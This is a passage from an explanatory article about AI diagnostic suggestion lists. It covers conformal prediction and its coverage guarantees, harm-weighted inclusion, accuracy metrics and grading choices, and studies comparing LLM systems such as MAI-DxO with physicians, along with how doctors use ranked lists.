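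The 80% is also an average over all the sets of past patients the developer might have collected. Any one set of nine may give a threshold that is too strict or too loose. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for this variation, which implies that with nine patients there is about a one-in-five chance that the true coverage is below 70%. They recommend using about 1,000 past cases, which typically keeps the coverage of a tool with a 90% target between 88% and 92%.

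### Empty lists and cumulative scores

With the cut-off of 0.30, a patient whose four possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.28, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20 gets an empty list, so the doctor would see no suggestions in the sort of case where she might want help. The guarantee allows this because a miss here can be offset by a hit on an easier patient. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the 1 − *p* score gives the shortest lists on average but tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often.

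A cumulative score addresses this problem. For each past case, the developer adds up the probabilities from the top of the ranking down to and including the correct diagnosis. If the tool ranked pneumonia first at 53.2% and embolism second at 29.8%, and the patient had an embolism, the score would be 0.532 + 0.298 = 0.83. The developer finds the threshold at the same position as before. For a new patient, the tool lists diagnoses from the top of the ranking and stops after the one that brings their total probability to the threshold, so the list always has at least one diagnosis.

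Suppose the threshold comes out at 0.75. The list for the patient with four nearly equal diagnoses then includes three of them, because the probabilities of the first two add up to only 0.55. The list for the patient with chest pain includes pneumonia and embolism, and the list for someone with a 95% chance of pneumonia includes only pneumonia.

The cumulative score usually makes the list somewhat longer, so developers still use both scores. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) applies the two side by side to medical LLMs. *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene* explains that the developers of Eye2Gene, which suggests the gene responsible for an inherited retinal disease, compared three methods and chose one that gave shorter lists on average.

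### What the guarantee does not promise

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over cases, so a doctor cannot conclude that a particular patient's list has an 80% chance of containing the right diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes describe the method as giving "personalized" uncertainty. For example, *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, correctly describes the guarantee as an average, but adds that each individual gets an uncertainty bound useful for personalised care. Only the list is specific to the individual. No method can guarantee a given coverage for every patient without further assumptions about how findings and diseases are distributed.

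A list with only one option is easy to misread. In the Arabic and English study, the target was 90%, but before any rescaling of its probabilities, Qwen's one-option lists were correct for only 83.8% of English questions and 70.8% of Arabic ones. Lists that contained every option were always correct, which raised the average. A doctor who assumed a single diagnosis was 90% certain would be overconfident in the cases where the tool's output looked most certain.

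Coverage can also differ between types of question. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports tests of three LLMs on clinical multiple-choice questions, with a coverage target of 90%. On diagnosis questions, the three models' coverage was 85.2%, 89.7% and 95.3%.

Embolism is not on the patient's list because every missed diagnosis counts equally when coverage is calculated. Only 5 in 100 chest-pain patients in the invented emergency department have an embolism, so a tool that never listed embolism could still reach 95% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point about groups of people. A tool that is always right for 90% of patients and always wrong for the other 10% has 90% coverage.

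### Separate thresholds for groups and diseases

A developer can guarantee coverage within a group by running the procedure separately on past cases from that group. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) did this for the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from the palest skin to the darkest. The lists were longer for the palest and darkest types. Equal coverage can therefore mean that doctors get less specific help with some patients than with others.

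Separate thresholds may change only a few lists. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) compared a shared threshold with thresholds that depended on which measurements were missing from a patient's record. In one comparison, the two approaches produced different lists for 4.5% of patients on average.

When thresholds are set separately for each disease, the tool checks each candidate disease against its own threshold, because the doctor does not yet know which disease the patient has. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) uses this method to distinguish Parkinson's disease from atypical parkinsonism, a group of disorders that resemble it. The threshold for atypical parkinsonism comes only from past patients who had that diagnosis. In the chest-pain example, if the eighth of nine scores from embolism patients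 were 0.80, the tool would list embolism whenever its probability was at least 20%, and embolism would return to the patient's list.

Setting a separate threshold for each disease requires far more data. To collect 1,000 past cases of embolism, the emergency department would have to record about 20,000 patients with chest pain. For a 90% target, any disease with fewer than nine past cases has no usable threshold, so the tool must put it on every list. A tool that covers hundreds of rare diseases could produce very long lists for this reason alone.

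### When the population changes

If new patients differ from past patients, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, use examples from skin images and tissue slides to show that conformal lists become unreliable when the images or the mix of diagnoses changes. They also think the method has limited practical value when there are few possible diagnoses, as is common in medical imaging.

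Suppose the emergency department's tool covers 40% of embolism patients and 82% of the rest, or about 80% overall. On the surgical ward, where 20% of patients have an embolism, the same tool would cover only 74%.

Developers can correct for some changes by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new patients. The method Angelopoulos and Bates describe works if the mix of findings changes but the same findings still imply the same probability of each disease. It would not suit the surgical ward, where sharp pain and low oxygen make embolism the most likely diagnosis. Setting a separate threshold for each disease would help there. If every disease had 80% coverage, overall coverage would be 80% for any mix of those diseases, provided each disease still produced the same findings.

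When change is gradual, a hospital can give recent cases more weight, but this also reduces the amount of usable data. If each case counts for 1% less than the one after it, even a very long record provides only as much information as about 200 equally weighted cases.

### Inclusion by harm

The harm rule compares the burden of having the doctor consider a disease, *C*, with the harm of missing it when the patient has it, *H*. *C* includes the doctor's time and the expense and risks of any test, and it applies whether or not the patient has the disease. If the probability of the disease is *p*, leaving it off the list does an average harm of *p* × *H*. Listing it is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

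Suppose that considering any of the three diagnoses costs 1 unit:

| Disease | Harm of missing it | Minimum probability | Patient's probability | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 10 | 10% | 53.2% | Yes |
| Pulmonary embolism | 40 | 2.5% | 29.8% | Yes |
| Muscle strain | 2 | 50% | 17.0% | No |

Embolism is now well above its cut-off. If testing for it required a scan that raised the cost to 4 units, the cut-off would be 10%, and embolism would still be on the list. Hullman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a possible melanoma, which may deserve follow-up even when psoriasis is more likely.

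The derivation assumes that listing a disease prevents all the harm of missing it. If a doctor would overlook or reject a listed embolism half the time, listing it prevents only half the harm, so the minimum probability for listing it doubles to 5%. The rule also assumes that each extra diagnosis adds a fixed burden, though a long list may make every item harder to pick out.

Any method that weighs danger against likelihood needs roughly correct probabilities. Someone must also decide how bad it would be to miss each diagnosis, and doctors and patients may reasonably disagree. Conformal prediction avoids this disagreement only by treating all misses as equally bad.

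A developer can combine the two approaches with conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe. This method limits the average loss instead of the share of misses. Dividing the harms in the table by 40 gives a loss of 1 for a missed embolism, 0.25 for missed pneumonia and 0.05 for a missed strain. The tool lengthens its lists until the average loss on past cases is slightly below the chosen limit. With a limit of 0.1 and 1,000 past cases, the target is 0.0991. This limit would still let the tool miss every embolism, because 5% of patients have one and missing them all would add 0.05 to the average loss. The developer would have to set the limit below 0.05 to rule that out.

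*Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (2024) instead penalises lists whose diagnoses are far apart in a hierarchy drawn up by experts. Its example of the problem is a conformal list of skin diagnoses that mixes benign and malignant conditions, which call for completely different actions. Lists of closely related diagnoses are easier to act on, but sometimes the doctor needs to see the mixture. For example, the fact that pneumonia and embolism need different treatments is a good reason to show both.

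### Lists that an LLM writes freely

Split conformal prediction needs a score for every possible diagnosis, which an LLM doesn't provide when it writes freely. Developers can get around this by restricting the LLM to a fixed set of answers. *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* restricts them to the ICD, the international catalogue of disease codes, and produces lists with a 90% target for human coders to refine. The tests with multiple-choice questions also restrict the answers, but a doctor diagnosing a real patient isn't given four options to choose from.

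The alternative is to sample answers and build a list from them. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, has the LLM restate a question in several ways, samples several answers to each version, and groups the answers that mean roughly the same thing. Each group's share of the answers is used as its probability, and a conformal threshold on the cumulative share sets how many groups to show.

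A threshold can't add a diagnosis that the LLM never produced. Azizi uses "matchability" to mean the share of cases in which the samples include the correct answer, and shows that coverage can't exceed it. AMIE's lists of up to ten diagnoses included the correct one in 59.1% of cases, so shortening them could not give 90% coverage.

Azizi's partial remedy is a classifier that predicts from the question alone whether the LLM is likely to produce the correct answer. Across 30 combinations of LLM and dataset, average coverage was 74% on the questions the classifier selected and 65% overall. The classifier's mistakes limit the gain. If the LLM fails to produce the correct answer for 20% of the selected questions, a 90% target guarantees only 70% coverage, and coverage can't exceed 80%. The LLMs tested were also small by 2026 standards.

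In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) add an entry for "everything else" when the correct answer may be missing from the samples, so that the list keeps the chosen coverage. They estimate the chance of a missing answer with the Good-Turing method, which in its basic form uses the share of samples whose answer appeared only once. If ten samples name pneumonia six times, embolism three times and a collapsed lung once, the estimate is 10%. If an LLM names pneumonia in all ten samples, the estimate is zero, even if the patient has an embolism. Calibration on past cases corrects for such errors on average, but not for each patient.

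A list that includes "everything else" always counts as correct, so Noorani and colleagues use that entry as rarely as they can. A doctor who sees the entry learns that the list may be incomplete, but not what else to test for. *SAFER* describes a system that can abstain, so it doesn't depend on sampling always finding an acceptable answer.

Calibration also requires a rule for deciding which written answers are correct. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with sets of chest X-ray reports rather than lists of diagnoses. An LLM wrote ten reports for each of 97 imaging studies, and radiologists judged 39.4% of the reports acceptable. Scores from CheXbert, an automatic labelling program that earlier conformal studies used to judge correctness, showed no positive association with the radiologists'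 judgments.

When Kontogeorgis and colleagues used CheXbert to calibrate for 70% coverage, one method produced sets of about five reports. By the radiologists' standard, 67% to 68% of these sets contained an acceptable report. Another method reached 75% to 76%, but showed nearly all ten reports. With a stricter CheXbert match, neither method found a usable threshold for that target. When calibrated on the radiologists' judgments instead, the second method found a threshold in at most 6 of 100 random splits of the data.

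The radiologists also judged 30 of the 97 original reports unacceptable, even though other radiologists had written them and they served as the reference answers. A developer calibrating a diagnostic list must likewise decide what counts as a correct answer, such as whether "lung infection" matches "pneumonia". A more generous matching rule gives shorter lists for the same stated coverage.

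## How the accuracy of a list is measured

Every published accuracy figure for a diagnostic list depends on how researchers match written answers to the correct diagnosis, how far down the list they look, and whether the other items affect the score. Depending on these choices, the same set of lists can have a measured success rate of 20% or 80%.

### Top-k accuracy and mean reciprocal rank

Top-*k* accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first *k* options, such as the first ten for top-10 accuracy. Mean reciprocal rank gives more credit when the correct diagnosis is higher on the list. Each case scores 1 divided by the rank of the correct diagnosis, or 0 if the diagnosis is absent, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores.

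Suppose a tool lists ten diagnoses for each of five invented patients with chest pain:

| Correct diagnosis | Rank on the list | Reciprocal rank | In top 1? | In top 3? | In top 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1 | 1.000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Muscle strain | 3 | 0.333 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heart attack | 2 | 0.500 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pulmonary embolism | Absent | 0 | No | No | No |
| Shingles | 8 | 0.125 | No | No | Yes |
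| **All five** | | **0.39** | **20%** | **60%** | **80%** |

A developer could truthfully advertise any of these percentages, so a top-k figure means little unless *k* is stated. Two tools can be compared only when they are tested on the same cases and scored at the same *k*.

Mean reciprocal rank depends heavily on the top of the list. Moving the heart attack from second place to first would raise the average by 0.10. Adding the missing embolism in second place would raise it by the same amount, though a doctor who reads the whole list would benefit far more from the addition. Adding the embolism in tenth place would raise the average by only 0.02. A tool that always puts the correct diagnosis second has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5, the same as a tool that puts it first for half its patients and omits it for the rest.

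Top-k accuracy and mean reciprocal rank, like coverage, count every miss equally, no matter how dangerous the missed disease is. If the tool had ranked the embolism third and left out the muscle strain, every figure in the bottom row would be the same.

A tool can also raise its top-k accuracy by padding its list. If it has three well-supported diagnoses, it can add seven unlikely ones, which will raise its top-10 accuracy if any of them turns out to be correct and will never lower it.

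### Grading near-misses and the rest of the list

The Bond scale, named after a 2012 comparison of diagnostic programs (Bond et al.), gives partial credit for near misses. A list scores 5 if it includes the correct diagnosis, 4 if it includes something very close, 3 for something closely related that might have helped, 2 for something related but unlikely to help, and 0 if nothing on it is close (there is no score of 1).

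Suppose a patient has pneumonia caused by *Legionella*, a bacterium that some common antibiotics do not treat. A list that includes "*Legionella* pneumonia" scores 5. A grader would probably give 4 to a list whose best item was "bacterial pneumonia". Only the best item counts, so adding more diagnoses to a list can raise its score but never lower it.

Two other ratings, appropriateness and comprehensiveness, cover the whole list. Appropriateness is how reasonable the listed diagnoses are for the patient. Comprehensiveness is how fully the list covers the diagnoses a doctor ought to consider. McDuff and colleagues had specialists rate AMIE's lists on both. A list containing only the correct diagnosis would score 5 on the Bond scale but could rate poorly for comprehensiveness. Padding a list tends to lower its appropriateness but can raise its comprehensiveness if some of the extra diagnoses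 deserve consideration.

These ratings are useful because they can show that a list omits a dangerous condition even when the patient turned out to have something else. For example, a list for chest pain that omits embolism is incomplete even if the patient has pneumonia. But the ratings depend on the graders' opinions, because tests can confirm whether a patient had an embolism but not whether a doctor should have considered one.

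### Who decides what counts as a match

Doctors often grade the lists. In a careful study they are blinded, meaning they don't know whether a doctor or a program wrote the list, so their views about AI are less likely to affect the score. Because doctors' time is expensive, researchers with many answers to grade may use an LLM instead.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to grade final diagnoses from doctors and from a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO, on a five-point scale written by physicians. A diagnosis scores 5 if it is the same as the published one or a more specific version of it. It scores 4 if the core disease is right and the error is too small to change treatment much, and 3 if the general category is right but the error would change the tests or the outlook. The study counted scores of 4 and 5 as correct.

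Under this rule, "bacterial pneumonia" might well fail for the patient with *Legionella*, because her doctor could choose the wrong antibiotic. The same answer would probably score 4 on the Bond scale, so a study that counted a 4 as correct would report higher accuracy from the same answers.

The Microsoft scale also gives a 3 to an answer that adds an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one. This rule discourages padding and makes sense when the task is to name one final diagnosis, but it would be a poor way to grade a ranked list, which is supposed to contain alternatives.

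To check the LLM's grades, Microsoft physicians independently graded 56 diagnoses from MAI-DxO and 56 from the doctors in the study. Nori and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. The physicians and the LLM disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians thought the LLM had been too strict.

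This makes it unlikely that a lenient grader inflated MAI-DxO's score, even though MAI-DxO itself ran on o3. Graders from outside Microsoft would have made the check more convincing. A check like this is essential because automatic graders can be badly wrong, as Kontogeorgis and colleagues found with chest X-ray reports.

### Published cases and training data

Published case reports are convenient for testing because they combine detailed findings with the diagnosis that doctors eventually settled on. But an LLM may have been trained on the same reports, including the diagnoses, so a high score could reflect memory. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible even for their cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are behind a paywall.

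One way to check whether a model is relying on memorized cases is to compare its accuracy on old and new ones. Nori and colleagues had 304 cases, published between 2017 and 2025, and held back the newest 56 until they had finished designing their system, MAI-DxO. Most of the 56 were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the other 248, so memorization probably doesn't explain its results.

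The check has to be repeated for each new model, because a case from early 2025 that was not in o3's training data may be in the training data of a model released a year later. According to KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO*, Microsoft later ran the system with GPT-5.5 and other newer models.

A case report can reveal the diagnosis even if it wasn't in the model's training data, because its author knew the diagnosis and may have kept the details that point to it and cut those that don't. Unpublished hospital records are less likely to have been in the training data or to be selective in this way, but their diagnoses are less reliable.

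### Strong final diagnoses and weak differentials

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 LLMs, including GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and several older models, on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. This is the test in which the models' lists of possible diagnoses were too narrow. Each case unfolds in stages, with questions that have one or more correct options, first about the differential diagnosis, then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Each model went through every case three times, giving 258 answers per run and 16,254 in total.

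The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where their failure rates often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one, so a model that named four out of five correct diagnoses failed, as did a model that named none. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* therefore overstates the result when it describes the models as unable to provide appropriate differentials more than 80% of the time.

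An all-or-nothing rule can make a fairly good model score very poorly. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time. A question about the final diagnosis is easier to get completely right because the answer is usually a single disease.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the accuracy figures include partial credit. In a statistical model of accuracy on individual questions, Rao and colleagues found that differential questions scored about 21 percentage points lower than final-diagnosis questions. The gap would be far larger if the models usually got the final diagnosis right but scored under 20% on differentials. A 21-point gap is still a serious weakness in a tool meant to suggest alternatives.

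Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on single answers too early. The failure rate alone doesn't show this, because a list also fails if it is too long. It also doesn't show that doctors would do better, because no doctors took the test.

The researchers turned off web search and did not enable optional reasoning modes, so models with such modes may do better in ordinary use. Models designed for multistep reasoning averaged 0.76 on the study's composite score, compared with 0.67 for the others.

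The composite score, PrIME-LLM, is calculated by plotting a model's accuracy on each of the five types of question as the distance from the center of a pentagon to a corner, then dividing the pentagon's area by the area for 100% accuracy on every type. A model with 90% accuracy on every type scores 0.81, because area depends on the square of the distances. Squaring also widens the gaps between models. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.78, while the models' overall accuracies all fell between 81% and 90%. The two measures still put the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

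An expert commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* praises the cases as closer to clinical practice than traditional multiple-choice tests. Their staged format does make them closer, but medical students still graded the answers against a fixed set of options, with one student per answer. A reasonable diagnosis missing from the manual's options could earn no credit.

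### An LLM and emergency doctors

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) compared an LLM with physicians in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. *Science* published the work on 30 April 2026 under a title without the word "superhuman". According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the LLM was a reasoning model from OpenAI, and the experiments included real patients whom the emergency department at Beth Israel in Boston had already treated. The researchers graded the diagnoses at three points, from triage (when staff first assess how urgent a case is) to hospital admission.

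In a comparison on 76 emergency cases, reported by the clinical reference service epocrates, blinded physicians rated the model's differential diagnoses as equal to or better than those of attending (senior) physicians at all three points of assessment. The difference was greatest at triage, where the model identified the correct diagnosis or something close to it in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), compared with 50.0% to 55.3% (38 to 42 patients) for the attending physicians.

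These records are better evidence about ordinary emergency work than a set of journal cases, because they came from patients who arrived at a hospital in the usual way, but they are a small sample from one hospital. The test covered only reasoning from text, so physicians could get no credit for anything they would have noticed by looking at a patient. Brodeur and colleagues called for prospective trials.

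The two studies scored lists differently, which may explain why Rao and colleagues found LLMs weakest at the early stage, where Brodeur and colleagues found their greatest advantage. If a patient had a pulmonary embolism, a list that included it alongside two odd alternatives would count as a success for Brodeur and colleagues but as a failure under Rao and colleagues' rule. A model can therefore list the right disease more often than doctors do and still rarely reproduce the list an expert would write.

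### MAI-DxO and step-by-step diagnosis

Most tests give the LLM a complete case and ask for an answer. Microsoft's researchers also wanted to test how well it decides what to find out. Each of their cases starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system being tested can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate LLM, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. For the patient with chest pain, the gatekeeper would not reveal that her oxygen was low until the system asked for a reading.

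MAI-DxO is a set of instructions for an existing LLM and can run on models from several companies. It has one model play five members of a medical panel:

- One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- One chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses.
- One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
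- One objects to expensive tests when a cheaper one would do.
- One checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel debates, then asks a question, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives its diagnosis. The system keeps a ranked list internally, but researchers grade only the final diagnosis. Its score is therefore closer to top-1 accuracy than to the top-10 figure for a tool such as AMIE.

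Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests at an estimated cost of $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. It then confirmed the diagnosis with a targeted test, for a total cost of $795.

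In the 2025 study, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the 304 cases correctly by itself and 81.9% with MAI-DxO's standard panel, while the estimated cost of diagnosis fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. A version that ran several panels and combined their conclusions reached 85.5%. The 21 doctors, all generalists, averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. They attempted only the 56 newest cases, and the researchers barred them from using search engines or any other outside resource.

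Lapid reported for Reuters that a new version of the study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives MAI-DxO's accuracy on the 304 cases as 83.2%, compared with 36.1% for generalists who could consult reference materials. KultureGeek gives the doctors' accuracy without references as 22%. Access to books and the internet therefore narrowed the gap from about 61 percentage points to 47. The comparison did not include specialists, who would usually handle such cases.

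Most of that accuracy comes from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, citing TechCrunch, reports that GPT-5 scored 78.9% with a short prompt and no panel. MAI-DxO raised that score by about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of $8,400 by about $3,000. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, much more, raising its score from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

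The *Science* study also used 325 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of anonymised hospital records. IBTimes UK reports an accuracy of 80.3% for MAI-DxO and 46.8% for the doctors. According to UA.News, the panel made no significant difference to accuracy or cost on these cases, so the result reflects the models alone.

The reference answers for the emergency cases are also less certain. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed records had the same error rate, a tool that was always right would score about 82% on them. The actual figure is unknown because the reviewed records may not have been typical and some corrections may have been minor.

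When someone in the simulation orders a test that the case file doesn't mention, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In early trials it answered "not available", but participants could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had given away the diagnosis. Even so, an LLM that knows the diagnosis may invent neater results than a laboratory would produce, because real patients often have a slightly abnormal blood test that means nothing.

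### Why the results differ

| Study | Answer required | Information supplied | What counts as correct | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Answers at each stage, including a differential | Written cases, in stages | Every correct option and no incorrect one | Differential failures often above 80%, lowest failure rates for final diagnosis |
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency cases | A differential | Hospital records at three points | A correct or near-correct diagnosis, judged by blinded physicians | At triage, 67.1% for the LLM and 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians |
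| MAI-DxO, 2026 | One final diagnosis | A short opening, then whatever the system requests | A close enough match to the reference diagnosis | On journal cases, 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for generalists |

The studies also tested different models, but this explains only part of the difference, because both the study by Rao and colleagues and the *Science* study of MAI-DxO tested GPT-5. In the study by Rao and colleagues, GPT-5 was among the best models, but all the models were weak at differentials. In the *Science* study, it solved nearly four-fifths of the difficult journal cases.

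Together, these results suggest that an LLM can be very good at reaching the final diagnosis without being good at listing all the reasonable alternatives. A doctor who disagrees with a tool's first suggestion needs the rest of the list to be sound, and a test that grades only one final answer doesn't measure that.

### What case reports cannot show about ordinary patients

Journals publish difficult or instructive cases, which usually excludes minor problems such as a pulled muscle. Nori and colleagues point out that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. They therefore could not measure false positives, where the system finds a disease that isn't there, and don't know whether MAI-DxO's advantage extends to common complaints.

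False positives can matter more than missed diagnoses in a clinic where serious disease is rare. Suppose a tool puts a rare disease first for 90% of the patients who have it and 5% of those who don't. In a collection of cases where half the patients have the disease, about 95% of the patients for whom the tool puts it first actually have it. In a clinic where one patient in 1,000 has the disease, that figure is about 2%. A doctor who had seen only the first figure would order many unnecessary tests.

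Emergency records include more common illnesses, but the selection of cases can still leave out much of the department's work. According to Libnanews, the MAI-DxO set contains only patients whom the hospital admitted after their emergency visit, and who had a clear complaint and a final diagnosis. It excludes direct admissions to intensive care. Most of the people with muscle strain in the invented emergency department would go home, so a set like this would leave them out.

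The doctors' low scores on journal cases, 20% or 36%, also show little about how often they are wrong in ordinary practice. The cases were selected for their difficulty, and the doctors could not refer the patient to a specialist, ask a colleague or wait a week to see what develops, as a family doctor can.

A correct diagnosis on paper also doesn't show that the patient would have been better off. The MAI-DxO tests did not assess whether the treatment was safe or what happened to the patient afterwards, and the cost figures are estimates from US price lists. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston are planning a study in which consenting patients will interact with MAI-DxO alongside their usual care, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently. Lapid reports that the study will test triage in emergency waiting rooms. Many people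 there have nothing serious, so the study could measure how often the system raises a false alarm.

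## How people choose from a ranked list

A doctor who uses a ranked-suggestion tool may see the correct diagnosis on the list and choose another. She may also think of the correct diagnosis when the list omits it. Her accuracy therefore depends on the quality of the list and on how often she does each of these things.

### The accuracy of the list and the person together

Let *c* be the tool's coverage. The selection rate, *s*, is how often the doctor chooses the correct diagnosis when it is on the list, and the recovery rate, *r*, is how often she reaches it anyway when it is missing. Every case belongs to one group or the other, so her assisted accuracy, *A*, is the sum of her correct answers in both:

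*A* = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

Suppose a tool covers 80% of the patients in the invented emergency department, and the doctor has a selection rate of 70% and a recovery rate of 10%. Out of 100 patients, 80 have the correct diagnosis on their list, and she chooses it for 56 of them. She also finds the correct diagnosis for 2 of the other 20, so her assisted accuracy is 58%.

The developer then lengthens the list, and coverage rises to 90%. If the doctor's two rates stayed the same, her accuracy would rise to 64%. But suppose the longer list is harder to use, so her selection rate falls to 60%, and looks more complete, so her recovery rate falls to 5%. Out of every 100 patients, she now gets 54 of the 90 covered patients right and, on average, 0.5 of the other 10. Her accuracy is 54.5%, so a list with better coverage has led to worse decisions.

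A doctor's selection rate can fall even if she is choosing as well as before. The tool ranked the correct diagnoses of the 10 newly covered patients low, and these patients may be hard cases for her too. But their difficulty can't explain the whole drop. If she had kept her 56 correct answers and got all 10 new patients wrong, her selection rate would still be 62%. The longer list must have led her to misdiagnose at least two patients whom she would otherwise have diagnosed correctly.

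Developers face a trade-off between keeping a list short and including the correct diagnosis. *Effects of Combinational Use of Additional Differential Diagnostic Generators* reports that adding the top ten diagnoses from a second program made a list about 10% more likely to include the correct one, but also longer.

### When the correct diagnosis is missing

Researchers can estimate the two human rates by giving doctors some lists that contain the correct diagnosis and some that don't. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, did this with 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. Each physician read 16 case histories that a program had compiled from real patients' answers, and had two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses. Half the physicians also saw the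 program's ten suggestions for each case. The researchers set coverage at 50% by choosing eight cases in which the suggestions included the correct diagnosis and eight in which they didn't.

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment in which 90 medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath. Some students received an alphabetical list of 17 diagnoses, which contained the correct one for three patients. The researchers warned these students that the correct diagnosis might not be on the list.

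| Group | Accuracy when the list had the correct diagnosis | Accuracy when it did not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with a list | 84.1% | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| Physicians without a list, same cases | 72.7% | 38.6% | 56.3% |
| Students with a list | 75% | 43% | 59% |
| Students without a list | 49% | 49% | 49% |

The first row follows the identity, since half of 84.1% plus half of 30.7% is 57.4%. The second row shows why a high selection rate doesn't prove that a list is useful. Physicians without the list also did much better on the cases the program got right, presumably because those cases were easier. The list seems to have added about 11 percentage points in those cases and taken away about 8 in the others, so the effects almost cancelled out.

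A list with these effects would help overall only if its coverage were above about 41%. For the students, the threshold is 19%. It rises to 31% if the students with lists are compared with another group of students, who had no list but were also told to write down every diagnosis they considered. That group's accuracy was 53%.

These thresholds are rough. In the physicians' trial, none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Among the students, lists that included the correct diagnosis clearly helped, but the loss from lists without it could have been due to chance.

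### Why people choose badly

One possible cause is anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first answer one sees. If pneumonia is at the top of the list for the patient with chest pain, the doctor may read a faint shadow on her X-ray as an infection, though a clot can also cause such a shadow. Doctors can also anchor on their own first idea. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a further analysis of the Japanese trial, Harada and colleagues report that most interns looked at the program's list soon after reading the case, while most of the more senior physicians made their own diagnoses before checking it.

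The list had less influence on the physicians' leading diagnosis than on their alternatives. With the list, the share of diagnoses that matched one of the program's suggestions rose by about 10 percentage points for first choices and about 18 points for second and third choices. A list can therefore change which alternatives a doctor considers without changing her leading diagnosis.

A doctor may also stop looking once one diagnosis fits. Pneumonia explains the patient's pain and low oxygen, so the doctor might not read as far as embolism or order the scan that would reveal it. Kämmer and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiment. Students with and without lists ordered about the same number of tests, between 22 and 24 of the 30 available, and those with lists spent longer on each case. But each test was free and took one click. A doctor who had to send a patient for a scan might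 well stop sooner.

A doctor could reject the right answer because she doesn't know the disease well. Suppose the list includes acute chest syndrome, a complication of sickle cell disease that causes chest pain and low oxygen. A doctor who has never treated it may choose a disease she sees every week instead. This is plausible and would undermine one of the main reasons for having a list, but the Japanese trial suggests that doctors also reject correct suggestions for other reasons. Its physicians left out a correct suggestion 14 of the 88 times they were given one, even though most of the diagnoses were common ones such as asthma, heart failure and pneumonia.

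Finally, the doctor may stop thinking beyond the list, which lowers her recovery rate. But when the correct diagnosis was missing from the list the students received, 66% of the lists they wrote still included it, compared with 69% for students who were told to write down their ideas but received no list. Fewer chose it as their final answer, 43% compared with 53%. If the difference is real, most of the harm came after the students had thought of the right diagnosis, when they preferred one on the list.

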